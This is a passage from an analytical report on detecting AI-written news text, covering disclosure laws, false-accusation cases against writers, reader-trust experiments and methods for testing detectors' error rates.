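| Content-based | 0.45 | 0.44 | 50.0% | 56.1% |
| Intent-based | 0.26 | 0.25 | 54.3% | 60.1% |

The researchers did not test the commercial detectors on the boundary-level definition because the detectors' output did not fit it. They could not test any detector on the author-based definition because most participants had contributed only one text they had written alone. A newspaper with years of a columnist's work would have enough samples for such a test.

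Pangram's 15.5% measures something different from the near-zero rates that other studies found on human writing, because this study counted a text that was 40% AI as human and treated a "mixed" verdict as a flag. The published rates imply that 148 texts counted as human. Of these, 95 contained no AI text, so the other 53 were partly AI-written. Pangram flagged 23 of the 148 and GPTZero flagged 17. All of those flags could have been on the partly AI-written texts, where the detectors would have been right to find AI.

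A simpler explanation for the poor results on intent is that the rule allowed AI to polish language, but a detector analyzes only the polished sentence, not the request behind it. Both commercial detectors scored below ADAL, a free classifier that reached an F1 of 0.57 while flagging as AI 99.9% of the sentences that the rule counted as human. The labels were not perfect, because another language model decided which sentences broke the rule, though its decisions closely matched those of two people who checked a sample of 70.

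Changing τ, and so the definition of an AI-generated document, can also greatly change a detector's score on the same texts. The researchers tested a simple statistical detector on six collections of texts and varied τ between 10% and 50%, a range they consider plausible. The detector's F1 changed by at least 0.07 on every collection and by as much as 0.8 on one. Two of the collections label every document AI-generated, although some of those documents contain no AI tokens according to the researchers' reconstruction.

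Dycke and colleagues conclude that developers should build detectors for specific uses instead of general ones. This supports specialising detectors by the rule they enforce rather than the kind of writing they check. A detector trained on news would still have to accept an AI-polished column at one newspaper and flag the same column at another. More training on news could help it find AI wording, but it still couldn't tell what a columnist had asked a chatbot to do.

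### Disclosure laws for news

Under Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act, anyone who uses AI professionally to generate or manipulate text must disclose this if the text is published to inform people about matters of public interest. The duty does not apply if the text has undergone "human review or editorial control" and a person or organisation holds editorial responsibility for publishing it. The Act set the rule to apply from 2 August 2026.

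This exemption could cover much of the AI text in ordinary newspapers. Hausmann's column would probably qualify, because the Financial Times edited it and takes responsibility for what it publishes. However, the editors seem not to have known about the AI when they edited it, so they could not have checked for errors a model might introduce. An outlet that runs a newsbot without human review would have to disclose its use of AI.

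The European Commission planned guidelines on Article 50 and a voluntary code of practice on labelling AI content. Under the first draft of the code, from December 2025, publishers that rely on the exemption would keep records of the human review and of who was responsible. Such records would be much better evidence than a detector's score. If two sites publish the same AI-written report and an editor at only one of them checks it, a detector will give both copies the same score, but only the unchecked copy needs a label.

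As introduced in the state legislature in early 2026, the New York FAIR News Act would require news organisations to label content that generative AI had substantially created and to have a person with editorial control review it before publication. An editor's review would therefore not remove the need for a label, although it can in the EU. Cleveland.com's practice of reviewing and labelling AI drafts is close to what the bill would require.

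The word "substantially" raises the same problem as τ. A detector could help a regulator find unlabelled articles written entirely by AI, but for a column like Hausmann's, someone would first have to decide whether condensing a draft counts as creating it.

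## What a false accusation costs writers and news organisations

A newsroom that labels its own AI-written articles, as Cleveland.com does, knows how it produced them, but outsiders who rely on a detector can put the same label on an article that a person wrote. This mistake can hurt any writer, but J-Guard's designers thought the danger to an honest reporter's reputation was one reason to treat news separately.

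### Why a false flag may do more damage in news

Readers can rarely check a report from a council meeting themselves, so they have to trust the people who produced it. Russell and colleagues cite a Pew survey in which 56% of Americans said they would feel less confident about a news article if they knew AI had written it. Wrongly flagging a report as AI-written could make readers doubt it even if it contains no errors.

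A false accusation could also influence the companies that distribute news or pay for it. Pangram names Substack, Quora and NewsGuard as clients. A platform could remove a flagged article or show it to fewer people, though it is unclear from the client list what Substack or Quora do with flagged articles. Advertisers could avoid a site on NewsGuard's list, but NewsGuard's analysts check the detector's results before they list a site, which should catch isolated errors.

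Freelancers can lose work without any public accusation. NPR's *Your writing was flagged as AI. What does that actually mean?* (2026) describes Sally McGraw, a ghostwriter who sent writing samples to a prospective client. The client replied that several detectors had flagged her work, and hired someone else. McGraw says she wrote every word and believes she lost the job because of the flags. The client says she chose the other writer for experience and fit. McGraw was not writing news, but an editor choosing between freelance reporters makes the same kind of decision.

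The cost of a mistake affects how certain an accuser should be. Suppose an editor thinks that a false accusation does c times as much harm as letting an AI-written article pass, and that the probability that AI wrote a particular article is p. Accusing the writer has an expected cost of (1 − p) × c, and saying nothing has an expected cost of p. Accusing does less harm only if

p > c / (c + 1).

If c is 20, the editor should be more than 95% sure. If c is 99, the figure is 99%.

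Suppose also that 5% of submissions are AI-written and a detector catches 90% of them. At a false positive rate of 1%, about 83% of its flags are correct, which is too few for either editor. At 0.1%, about 98% are correct, which is enough for the first editor but not the second. The argument from credibility therefore supports a strict threshold and further checks, but not the need for a separate news detector, because an editor can apply both precautions to a general one.

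### Jonathan Alpert's essay in the New York Times

On 25 November 2026 the New York Times published an essay by the psychotherapist Jonathan Alpert against cutting off relatives over politics. Readers soon posted Pangram results that attributed more than 70% of the text to AI. Dupré (2026) reports in *Did the New York Times Just Accidentally Publish an AI-Generated Article?* that Futurism got the same result. Several of Alpert's other 2026 articles scored above 90%, and a handful scored 100%.

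Alpert says he did not use AI to write the essay or any of the other articles. He told Futurism that he occasionally accepts automatic spelling and grammar suggestions, and that the essay went through several rounds of revision with the newspaper's editors. He suspects that some of the criticism is politically motivated. The accusation is serious because in May the Times banned contributors from using generative AI even to "clean up, edit, improve, or rephrase" their writing. The newspaper did not respond to Futurism's request for comment.

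Futurism also tested articles Alpert published in the 2010s, including a 2012 New York Times essay. Pangram labelled them 100% human-written. If Pangram were mistaking a lifelong style for AI, it should have flagged those too. Alpert replies that his writing has changed since then and that many editors have helped shape it.

A writer's style can change in ten years without AI, so his explanation is possible. Pangram may also have trained on the older articles. VeryFinePrint (2026), in *Scanning for Pangram errors*, explains that a detector might remember texts its developers labelled "human" instead of recognising human writing in general. The author, who runs a community for romance readers, found no flags on stories posted to the fiction site RoyalRoad before ChatGPT's release. But those stories were online too, so a detector could have trained on them. Old writing that Alpert never published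 would be a better test.

The number of flagged articles makes an isolated glitch unlikely. A systematic error is harder to rule out, because if a feature of Alpert's current style caused one false positive, it could cause them all. The articles appeared in several outlets, so one newspaper's editing probably does not explain the pattern. The tests show that Pangram scores his recent articles very differently from his old ones, but they can't show why.

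### Freddie deBoer's 300 words

In July 2026 someone accused the essayist Freddie deBoer of using AI in a post from about a year earlier, citing a section about the author Ta-Nehisi Coates. In *I Wouldn't Say Pangram is Broken*, deBoer (2026) says that no language model wrote or edited anything he publishes. He ran the section through Pangram and got the same result as his accuser. He then tested the whole essay, and later smaller pieces of the section.

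| Text | Approximate length | Pangram's result |
|---|---|---|
| Whole essay | 5,000 words | 100% human |
| Section about Coates | 300 words | 100% AI |
| Pieces of that section | Under 300 words | 100% human |

Pangram reported high confidence in its verdicts on both the essay and the section, but one of them must be wrong. If deBoer wrote the section, the flag is a false positive. If a language model wrote it, about 6% of the essay was AI-generated and Pangram missed it. This error doesn't clear deBoer, and neither does the essay's 2025 date, since chatbots were already common by then.

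Pangram's verdict on a passage evidently depends on the text around it. deBoer reports that he could get AI text cleared by placing it inside human writing, and human text flagged by placing it inside AI writing. Max Spero, Pangram's chief executive, told NPR that the detector can make mistakes, particularly when it has little writing to evaluate. That is a reason to give a verdict on 5,000 words more weight than one on 300. But an editor who scans only whole articles could miss an AI-written paragraph that a reporter pasted into a long piece of human writing.

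Testing one section after another also makes a false flag more likely. If a detector wrongly flags 0.1% of short human passages, the chance of at least one false flag among 16 passages is

1 − 0.999¹⁶ ≈ 1.6%.

At a false positive rate of 1%, the chance is about 15%. These figures assume the errors are independent, which is doubtful for passages by one writer. Still, the detector's single-test error rate does not apply when someone searches an essay for its most suspicious section.

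A result of "100% AI" can also mislead readers. As deBoer points out, the percentage estimates how much of the text AI wrote, but many people take it to mean that the detector is completely certain. Pangram reports its confidence separately. deBoer also says that he can easily write text that Pangram flags. Because he was trying to provoke errors, his experiments can't show how often they happen in ordinary articles.

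### Experiments with AI labels

Neither case is a confirmed false positive that harmed a news organisation. Experiments with labels offer indirect evidence of how a false positive might affect readers' trust.

The most relevant experiment put AI labels on headlines that people had written. Altay and Gilardi (2024), in *People are skeptical of headlines labeled as AI-generated*, ran two studies with 4,976 participants in total. In the first, about 2,000 Americans each saw 16 headlines. Half were true, and ChatGPT had written half. Participants rated, from 1 to 6, either each headline's accuracy or their willingness to share it. For one group, the researchers wrongly labelled half of the human-written headlines as AI-generated. The wrong label lowered those headlines' ratings by 0.12 to 0.20 points, depending on which unlabelled headlines served as the comparison. True headlines lost at least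 as much as false ones.

A later British study, *AI labeling reduces the perceived accuracy of online content* (Wang, Sturgis and de Kadt, 2025), found an effect of similar size on a full article. The researchers surveyed a random sample of 3,861 adults in mid-2024. Everyone read an article about universal basic income on a page designed to resemble BBC News. For half of them, the article ended with a statement that ChatGPT had generated it. The label lowered the article's perceived accuracy by 0.163 points on a five-point scale.

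The table shows each effect as a share of its scale's range, which is five points in the first study and four in the second.

| Study | Label | Fall in rating | Share of range |
|---|---|---|---|
| Altay and Gilardi | "AI" on human-written headlines | 0.12–0.20 | 2.4–4.0% |
| Altay and Gilardi | "AI" on AI-written headlines | 0.17 | 3.4% |
| Altay and Gilardi | "False" on false headlines | 0.56 | 11.2% |
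| Wang and colleagues | "AI" on a news article | 0.163 | 4.1% |

Without labels, Altay and Gilardi's participants rated ChatGPT's headlines as slightly more accurate than the human-written ones, so the penalty did not come from poor writing. The second study, with about 3,000 Americans and Britons, suggests that people assume "AI-generated" means fully automated. The label had little effect when the researchers explained that AI had only polished a journalist's text, or had written a first draft from a journalist's sources. When they said that AI had chosen the topic and written everything, the penalty was about the same as with no explanation. Calling a column "AI-generated" without explanation, when AI only polished a few sentences, may therefore make readers think AI did far more than it did.

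In *Or they could just not use it?*, Toff and Simon showed Americans real AI-generated articles from a start-up called HeyWire AI. On average, participants trusted the articles less when they carried an AI label, but did not rate them as less accurate or fair. Trust fell mainly among people who already trusted the news and knew more about how journalists work, who may also be the most likely to pay for a newspaper. Listing the article's sources largely removed the drop in trust. A newspaper falsely accused of using AI could also list its sources, although this would not show who wrote the article.

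Explaining AI use in more detail can reduce readers' trust. In *Full Disclosure, Less Trust?* (Prajod, Cools and colleagues, 2026), 40 people read short articles from a fictional outlet. One-line notices about AI use did not reduce their trust, but detailed notices did, even though these said that human editors had reviewed the text. Fewer participants were willing to subscribe after reading the detailed notices. The study was too small to rule out that one-line notices have an effect as modest as those in the table.

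The damage to one article does not seem to spread quickly to the rest of the press. Altay and Gilardi found no fall in general trust in news, and Wang and colleagues found no increase in concern about online misinformation. In the British study, the label reduced people's interest in the policy but not their support for it.

These experiments probably understate the harm of a public accusation. The headlines had no named author or newspaper, so nobody had a reputation to lose. The labels also did not suggest that anyone had lied, whereas flagging an essay whose author denies using AI does. *Is This Book AI-Generated?* (2026) notes that readers in online bookshops form their own suspicions without any label. Ratings collected minutes after someone reads an article also cannot measure how many editors later decide not to hire its author.

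### The argument over accusing individual writers

Some critics object to using a detector's flags against individuals, however accurate the detector is. The dispute grew in October 2026, when Simbarashe Kundizeza won the Caine Prize for African Writing with a story that Pangram flagged almost entirely as AI-generated. Kundizeza says the story is entirely his own work, according to The Week's *Pangram* (2026). In *Pangram is not an oracle*, a newsletter article prompted by the accusation, Emily (2026) asks what a detector's overall accuracy means for its result on a single text.

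People often confuse a detector's false positive rate with the chance that a flagged writer is innocent. Pangram's reported false positive rate of one in 24,000 is the chance that it will flag a human-written text. VeryFinePrint confuses them when it uses an earlier figure to claim that a flagged text has only a one in ten thousand chance of being human-written. The share of flagged writers who are innocent also depends on how much of the checked text is AI-generated. AI text is common enough that most flags are probably right, but the company's error rate alone isn't enough to work out how many.

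Who uses the detector also matters. In *Pangram Overreach and the Context of Truth-finding*, Reijers (2026) imagines a parent who builds accurate software for detecting exam cheating. In one story, the parent gives it to a teacher, who discusses the results with the class. In the other, the parent scans schools around the world and reports suspected cheating at schools the parent knows nothing about. The software is equally accurate in both. In a newspaper dispute, an editor with the writer's drafts is in the teacher's position, while a stranger who has only the published text is closer to the parent scanning schools.

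Better detectors may make this problem worse, because people are more likely to treat their results as final. The essay *the wrong seam* argues that people ignore weak detectors but believe strong ones. In *The Problem with AI Detector Companies*, Requarth argues that the companies have a conflict of interest when they encourage public outrage about AI writing, though he later acknowledged that part of his article was wrong.

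Fear of being flagged also changes how people write. McGraw now avoids em dashes and sometimes leaves out commas on purpose, hoping the inconsistency will look human. Alex Kirshner, a Slate writer quoted in The Week, runs his work through Pangram before anyone else sees it and has rewritten sentences to get a better result.

Defenders reply that the flags are usually right. Whitcomb (2026), in *Pangram works, please stop committing fraud*, argues that presenting AI writing as one's own is fraud and that Pangram can expose it. He cites a test of the claim that detectors penalise African writers for careful, formal English. Pangram flagged none of 150 articles that the Pan African Review published before 2024, but flagged a growing share of later ones. The false positive rate could still be as high as about 2%, because the sample was only 150 articles. The old articles may also have been in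 Pangram's training data, though the person who ran the test addressed this objection.

Several well-known cases support the detectors' defenders. Druckenmiller confirmed that he had used AI for his Wall Street Journal column, and the Financial Times confirmed that AI was used for Hausmann's. Proven mistakes are harder to find. NPR's report includes one clear example, in which a detector labelled a passage from science writer Janelle Shane's 2019 book as machine-generated with 98.7% confidence. But that was in late 2022, with a much older generation of tools. Pangram also flagged five newspaper opinion pieces from before December 2022, almost certainly by mistake, but this happened in a research test and involved no public accusation.

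Neither list gives a reliable error rate. Reporters tend to pursue cases involving famous authors and striking scores, and writers whose newspapers permit AI lose less by admitting they used it. False positives on recent work are hard to prove, and editors who reject a freelancer because of a flag may never say so. The tests on old articles are better evidence of how often Pangram is wrong.

A writer's denial is also hard to interpret. *Unspectacular Feed* (2026) describes 13 experiments in which people who disclosed using AI were trusted less, whether or not they had to disclose it, so a writer who used AI has a reason to deny it. Others may sincerely consider their use too minor to count. Ronacher (2026), in *Interpreting Pangram*, says that people who use a language model as a writing assistant will probably find their posts scored as 100% AI, even when they don't see the posts that way.

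### Evidence that can clear a writer

Even Pangram advises against treating a flag as proof. Its *Myths and Misconceptions about AI Detection*, aimed at teachers, compares an AI detector to a metal detector, whose alarm doesn't justify an immediate arrest. It recommends examining the document's revision history and asking the student how they wrote it. A newsroom can do the same, and often has more records to examine.

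| Evidence | What it can show | What it can't rule out |
|---|---|---|
| Version history | The text developed through false starts and corrections | The writer typed out AI text by hand |
| Notes and recordings | The reporter gathered the facts and quotations | AI drafted the article from them |
| Drafts exchanged with editors | Who introduced a flagged passage | AI use before the first draft |
| Chatbot logs | What the writer asked the model to do | Use of another account or tool |

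Version history is probably the most useful evidence for a writer wrongly accused of using AI, because faking hours of plausible revisions takes more effort than pasting in a finished article. A large block of text that appears all at once is worth asking the writer about, but they may have moved it from another document. Notes are better evidence that a reporter didn't invent facts than that they didn't use AI to write the article.

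In Alpert's case, the drafts he exchanged with the New York Times could show whether the flagged wording was in his original submission or was added during editing. His older articles are less useful as evidence because Pangram labelled them "human", which fits both his account and his accusers'. If it had flagged them, that would have been strong evidence that it misclassifies his style.

Alpert asks whether writers must now spend extra time documenting how they work in case they need to defend themselves. Many word processors save earlier versions automatically, so the burden may be small. But someone who writes by hand or moves text between programs may have no continuous record, and its absence is not evidence of AI use. Reporters' notes may also identify confidential sources, so a reporter can show them privately to an editor but cannot post them online to answer a stranger's accusation.

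Before questioning a writer, an editor should run the complete article through the detector, not just rely on an excerpt or someone else's screenshot. Whitcomb reproduces an exchange in which Spero accused a critic of altering an image of a Pangram result. The editor should then show the writer which passages the detector flagged and let the writer explain them. A flagged quotation may have an innocent explanation, since Pangram notes that reporters may not know when the people they quote have used AI to write their replies. A second detector can help, but the two may agree only because both misread the same style. If the writer disputes the result, an editor who did not make the original accusation should review the evidence.

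Neil Clarke, who edits the science-fiction magazine Clarkesworld, told NPR that suspicious submissions "should end in rejection, not an accusation". This spares the writer public embarrassment, but a writer who never learns that their work was flagged cannot contest it. McGraw could respond only because her client told her about the results. A newspaper cannot quietly reject an article it has already published, and any correction or removal becomes a public judgment about the author.

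## How a news detector should be tested

An editor deciding whether to question a writer over a flag needs to know how often the detector is wrong about that kind of article. Many published results are little help because they measure how well a detector separates human from AI text on average. J-Guard's paper, for example, gives AUROC but no false positive rate.

### Why AUROC and accuracy mislead

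AUROC averages a detector's recall over every possible false positive rate, from 0% to 100%. *Beyond Easy Wins* (2025) points out that AUROC weights these rates equally, including rates far too high for practical use. Only 1% of the weight goes to false positive rates below 1%, where a newspaper would want to operate.

A detector can therefore have a high AUROC and still be useless to a newsroom. *A Practical Examination of AI-Generated Text Detectors for Large Language Models* (2024) describes one with an AUROC of 0.89 that caught less than 20% of AI texts at a 1% false positive rate. Suppose it checked 170,000 human-written articles and 17,000 AI-written ones, roughly the mix Pangram reported in the newspaper audit. It would catch fewer than 3,400 of the AI articles and wrongly flag 1,700 human ones, so at least a third of its flags would be wrong.

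*Beyond Easy Wins* proposes a weighted AUROC that gives more importance to low false positive rates. The weight falls by half for every five percentage points:

weight at false positive rate t ∝ 2^(−20t).

This is an improvement, but half the total weight still falls on false positive rates above 5%, and only about 13% on rates below 1%. A detector could score well mostly because of its performance at settings no newspaper would use.

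Accuracy is also misleading when few articles are AI-written. Many tests use equal numbers of human and AI texts, and a detector that catches 95% of AI texts and wrongly flags 5% of human ones is 95% accurate on them. But if only 100 of 10,000 articles are AI-written, it will flag 95 of those and 495 human-written ones, so about five in six of its flags will be wrong. A program that never flagged anything would be 99% accurate on the same articles.

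*The Science of Detecting LLM-Generated Texts* (2023) gives the extreme example of one detector that identifies 1% of AI texts perfectly and guesses on the rest, and another that is right 50.5% of the time on all texts. Both have the same average accuracy, but only the first ever gives a result worth acting on.

Measuring recall at a fixed, very low false positive rate avoids these problems. The tester chooses a tolerable rate, such as 0.1%, finds the threshold that achieves it on human-written news, and measures what share of AI-written news the detector catches at that threshold.

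### What an error rate means for real newspapers

Even at a false positive rate of 1%, about nine in ten flags in the audit by Russell and colleagues would be correct. But this is an average that varies greatly between newspapers.

The share of mistakes at each newspaper depends on how many of its articles the detector flags:

share of flags that are wrong = false positive rate × human-written share / flagged share.

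The table applies this formula to several groups of newspapers from the audit, using the unflagged share as the human-written share.

| | Articles flagged | Flags that are wrong at a 0.10% rate | Flags that are wrong at a 1% rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boone Newsmedia | 18.3% | 0.4% | 4.5% |
| All newspapers | 9.1% | 1% | 10% |
| Print circulation above 100,000 | 1.7% | 6% | 58% |
| News in three national papers | 0.71% | 14% | Not possible |

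The last entry is impossible because a 1% false positive rate would have produced more flags than Pangram raised. A low share of flagged articles therefore limits how high the false positive rate can be, but a larger part of those flags may be mistakes. A flag is weaker evidence of AI use in an article from a newspaper that rarely uses AI than in one from a newspaper that uses it often.

These figures assume that the false positive rate is the same at every newspaper, although the 0.10% comes from opinion pieces in three national papers. Across the plausible range for that rate, 0.04% to 0.23%, between 6% and 32% of the flags on national news would be wrong. If Pangram missed some AI articles, there were fewer human-written articles than the figures assume, and so slightly fewer false flags. The formula describes an average flag, so an editor who knows more about an article, such as who wrote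 it, should take that into account.

### Choosing the tolerated error first

Jabarian and Imas recommend that anyone choosing a detector first set a "policy cap", the highest false positive rate they will accept, then adjust each detector's threshold to meet the cap and compare how much AI text each one misses. This amounts to comparing recall at a fixed false positive rate, in the form of a rule that an institution can adopt.

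A common cap is necessary because different detectors' scores are not comparable. Jabarian and Imas note in the later version of their paper that companies don't disclose how they set their thresholds. Even one detector's scores can mean different things for different kinds of writing. In their tests, Pangram best separated human and AI text at a threshold of 0.24 for news, 0.002 for restaurant reviews and 1.0 for novels.

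The table shows how much of Claude Opus 4's writing each detector missed under three caps, across all six kinds of text in the study.

| | Cap of 0.01% | Cap of 0.5% | Cap of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pangram | 1.8% | 0.35% | 0.15% |
| Originality.ai | 51% | 23% | 14% |
| GPTZero | 100% | 100% | 2.9% |
| RoBERTa trained on GPT-2 text | 100% | 99.7% | 99.5% |

GPTZero's AUROC on these texts was at least 0.96 for every kind of writing, yet it caught no AI texts when its false positive rate was capped at 0.5%. It apparently gave about 14 of the 1,992 human texts the same top score as most of the AI ones, so any threshold high enough to avoid flagging those 14 also missed the AI texts. GPTZero would be nearly as good as Pangram for an editor who could accept a 1% false positive rate, but unusable for one who needed 0.5%.

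The study had too few human texts to test its strictest cap, 0.01%, properly. A single mistake in 1,992 human texts is a rate of 0.05%. Pangram and Originality.ai each made one mistake at that setting, so strictly speaking they failed. A tester should also set the threshold on one group of articles and check it on another, which Jabarian and Imas did not do.

A test should check accuracy at different text lengths. On restaurant reviews of under 50 words, the false positive rate rose to 2.5% for Pangram and 3.3% for GPTZero, although there were only about 30 such reviews. Originality.ai did not score some of the shortest texts. A detector that skips difficult texts can seem more accurate than one that scores everything, so a test should also report how many texts each detector left unscored.

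### How many human-written articles a test needs

A clean result on a small sample is weak evidence of a low error rate. If the true false positive rate is f, the chance that a detector makes no mistakes on n human-written articles is

(1 − f)ⁿ ≈ exp(−nf).

This chance falls to 5% when nf is about 3, so after a test with no mistakes, the tester can be about 95% confident that the true rate is below 3/n.

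| Human-written texts, with no mistakes | Upper limit on the false positive rate |
|---|---|
| 200 | 1.5% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |
| 9,687 | 0.03% |
| 30,000 | 0.01% |
| 300,000 | 0.001% |

The first row matches the test in *Synthetic Sources?*, and a false positive rate of 1.5% would still produce about 2,500 false flags on the audit's human-written articles. The 9,687 texts that Desai and colleagues used support a much stronger claim about Pangram 4.1, although only some of them were news. Confirming the 0.001% false positive rate that Pangram reports for news would take hundreds of thousands of articles. Most researchers can't collect that many by hand, but many newspapers have more than that in their archives.

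### Old articles as known human writing

Newspapers are unusually well placed to test a detector on writing that predates capable language models, because they have decades of dated articles, often by reporters who still work for them.

*A Large Scale Social Web Audit of AI Generated Text Detection Systems* (Dutta, Jaimini and colleagues, 2026) applied the method to Reddit and YouTube comments about American politics. The older comments date from before GPT-2's release in 2019. The researchers set two of the detectors, RAIDAR and Ghostbuster, to a 1% false positive rate on the detectors' usual test data, but that low rate did not carry over to ordinary writing. In the main tests, the two flagged 9% to 21% of the old comments. RADAR, which the researchers used without adjustment, flagged 40% to 73%.

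The old comments also affect how to interpret the results for newer ones. On a forum for Democrats, Binoculars flagged 15.1% of comments from 2024 and 15.2% of the older ones, so the 2024 figure alone doesn't show that AI wrote one comment in seven.

Dutta and colleagues also conclude that detectors are slightly more likely to flag liberal writing than conservative writing. The table shows the share of old comments from two Reddit forums that detectors flagged.

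| | Democrats' forum | Republicans' forum |
|---|---|---|
| RADAR | 62.5% | 40.0% |
| RAIDAR | 17.9% | 11.2% |
| Binoculars | 15.2% | 14.6% |
| Ghostbuster | 13.3% | 18.1% |

The evidence for a general political bias is mixed. The only large gap comes from RADAR, which flagged a lot of text of all kinds, and Ghostbuster showed a gap in the opposite direction. RAIDAR flagged YouTube comments on Fox News videos slightly more often than those on CNN videos. The forums may differ in subject and dialect as well as politics. The audit included no journalism and no commercial detectors, so it doesn't show that Pangram is biased against liberal columnists. But it is a good reason to test news detectors on opinion pages of different political leanings.

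*The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* applied the method on a much larger scale. The researchers sampled 5.1 million web pages from 71 snapshots of the web taken between 2019 and August 2026, and treated the 30 snapshots from before 2022 as human-written. Because the old and new pages came from the same archive and were processed the same way, the test captured errors caused by menus and templates as well as by prose.

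They tested two free detectors, Binoculars and an open model from Pangram that is smaller than its commercial product. They set both to a 1% false positive rate on standard test texts. The table shows the share of old pages each one flagged.

| | Open Pangram model | Binoculars |
|---|---|---|
| English-only pages | 4.5% | 3.0% |
| English pages with another language | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| English-only, 500–900 characters | 3.7% | 6.9% |
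| English-only, 1,800 characters or more | 5.9% | 1.3% |

The open model would have flagged AI text on about 10% of all pre-ChatGPT pages containing English. The commercial Pangram 4 flagged almost none of the old pages it checked, so the open model was the problem.

A newspaper could use the same design by running the detector on its own articles from before 2020, taken from the same sections as its new submissions and extracted with the same software. Nobody has yet done this for the small local papers where Russell and colleagues found most of the AI text in their audit.

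### Where old articles fall short

A detector trained on old articles may make more mistakes on new writing, so unpublished drafts and paywalled articles are a better test. A developer who retrains a detector on its false positives should not test it on those same articles. Dutta and colleagues retrained RAIDAR this way, which lowered the share of old comments it flagged on Fox News videos from 14.8% to 9.3%. Measuring such an improvement fairly requires comments that the detector has never seen.

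Dates in a text can also reveal its age. Desai and colleagues found that 9.5% of Claude Opus 5.5's explanations for human-written texts cited a date as evidence that the text was older than language models. Changing the dates made little difference to its verdicts on human text. But when it used this reasoning on human texts that AI had rewritten, it correctly identified who wrote the wording only 35.4% of the time, compared with 80.3% overall. Researchers who create AI-written news by rewriting old articles should therefore update the dates, because old dates may make the AI text look human.

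An old publication date doesn't guarantee that the text is old. Desai and colleagues had to remove web pages dated before 2022 because someone had later added AI-written summaries to them. Newspapers can add similar summaries to their archives, so copies saved at the time are safer to use than the current web pages. Scanned newspapers raise another problem, because software can introduce errors when it extracts their text. *Claiming to Detect AI-Written Texts* notes that Pangram 4.1's documentation includes a warning about such errors in text extracted from PDF files.

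A tester should count old template-written stories, such as the Associated Press's earnings reports, separately from reporters' work.

Human writing may also change. Reporters now cover new subjects, and some may pick up phrases from the AI text they read. That may be why Gemini 4 Carbon flagged recent news slightly more often than older texts, though some of those articles may have been AI-written. To find out, a newsroom could ask reporters to write some new articles in an editor that records every keystroke, as Dycke and colleagues did with essays. A few hundred such articles would be too few to confirm a very low error rate, but could show whether the rate had risen sharply since the archived articles were written.

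### Whether two detectors make the same mistakes

An editor might require two detectors to agree before treating an article as suspicious. This helps only if the detectors don't wrongly flag the same articles. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* tested this on 1.77 million old pages containing English. If the open Pangram model and Binoculars made their mistakes independently, 5,422 pages would be expected to be flagged by both. The actual number was 5,278.

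Requiring the open Pangram model and Binoculars to agree would have cut the false positive rate to 0.3%, from about 10% for the open Pangram model alone and 3% for Binoculars alone. But their errors may be less independent than they seem. The open Pangram model made more mistakes on long pages and Binoculars on short ones, which could hide a tendency to misclassify the same pages among texts of similar length.

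Requiring both detectors to agree also means missing more AI text. On one standard collection of AI texts, each detector caught about 72% on its own, but both flagged only 58%. On texts that people had written with a language model's help, the open Pangram model alone caught 94%, but both detectors flagged only 34%. Requiring agreement may therefore suit a search for fully automated articles, but it would miss many of the partly AI-written articles in ordinary newspapers.

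The two detectors work in different ways, which probably explains why their false positives overlapped so little. Two products from one company are less useful as a check on each other. Pangram 4 missed 36% of the AI texts that the open Pangram model missed, but only 4% of those the open model caught. Russell and colleagues made a better choice by comparing Pangram with GPTZero, but did not test whether the two make independent mistakes on old news.

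### Wire stories, small papers and other features of news

One wire story can appear in hundreds of newspapers. Suppose a test contains 10,000 human-written articles, including 100 copies of the same story. If the detector flags those copies as AI-generated and makes no other mistakes, its false positive rate will be 1%, even though it misclassified only one story. If it classifies the story correctly, that one success is counted 100 times. A test should therefore group near-identical articles and count each group once. It should also keep all copies of a story in either the training data or the test data, so that a detector isn't tested on a story it was trained on. The same applies to articles shared within newspaper chains. Russell and colleagues note that Advance Publications often shares articles among its sites.

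An average error rate can hide a serious problem in one part of a newspaper. Testers should report results separately by outlet, topic and length, and for the formulaic items most likely to cause errors, such as weather alerts, match results, obituaries and police logs. Each group needs enough articles of its own. If a detector makes no mistakes on 300 police logs, the 3/n rule shows only that its error rate on them is probably below 1%.

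Articles in other languages need their own thresholds. The open Pangram model had a 28.5% error rate on web pages that combined English with another language. This is a reason for caution with American newspapers that publish in both English and Spanish, although much of the second language on the tested pages may have been in menus. Recall is even harder to measure. The collection that *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* used for other languages contained no Spanish, and its AI texts came from models of about 2023. Most non-English articles in the newspaper audit are in Spanish, so a test on recent Spanish-language news would be especially useful.

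The tester also has to decide whether the detector is judging passages, whole articles or whole sites. A detector can clear a whole essay and flag one section of it, as Freddie deBoer found with Pangram. A newspaper that intends to act on flagged passages should measure how often the detector flags passages by human writers, and a platform that intends to remove whole sites should measure how often its removal rule would select a genuine one. An error rate for articles can't replace either measurement, because a long article has many passages and a detector can repeat the same mistake across a site's archive.

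### Which AI-written articles to include

A tester can use old articles to measure a detector's false positives, but needs articles known to be AI-written to measure how much AI text it misses. The second result depends heavily on how people made the AI-written articles.

Perrone and Romano (2026), in *ARB*, started with 1,800 human texts, a third of them news reports. Four small, freely available language models wrote new texts from scratch and also rewrote the human ones. The researchers measured the detectors' recall at a 1% false positive rate. Fast-DetectGPT caught 91% of the texts that the models wrote from scratch but only 31% of the human texts they rewrote. For Binoculars, recall fell from 94% to 15%.

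When a model rewrote its own text, Fast-DetectGPT still caught 78% and Binoculars 83%, so rewriting alone did not cause the fall. The detectors seem to have relied partly on features that survive from the human draft. Since many journalists use AI to edit their own writing, a test made only of articles generated from headlines would greatly overstate how much AI text a detector catches in a newsroom.

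Some writers also try to avoid detection. Jabarian and Imas ran their AI-written news through StealthGPT, a tool that rewrites AI text to make it look human. Pangram missed 1% to 4% of the rewritten articles, depending on which model wrote the original, and Originality.ai missed 4% to 7%. GPTZero missed 35% to 57%, although it had missed less than 2% of the same articles before rewriting. A newspaper worried about deception would need this test, but one mainly worried about careless use of AI could give it less weight.

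The test articles must also come from current models. In *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content*, Binoculars caught 73% of the AI texts in a collection built mostly with models from around 2023. But on real web pages, a statistical analysis suggested that it flagged AI text hardly more often than human text. That estimate depends on the analysis's assumptions, but newer models could plausibly explain the drop. Testers can cover many models. Desai and colleagues generated stories, news articles and opinion pieces with 34 models from 11 companies.

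These results will go out of date. Jabarian and Imas call for regular public audits of detectors, similar to the stress tests that regulators run on banks. A newsroom should at least repeat its own test whenever the detector changes or its writers start using a new model.

### Settings for three users

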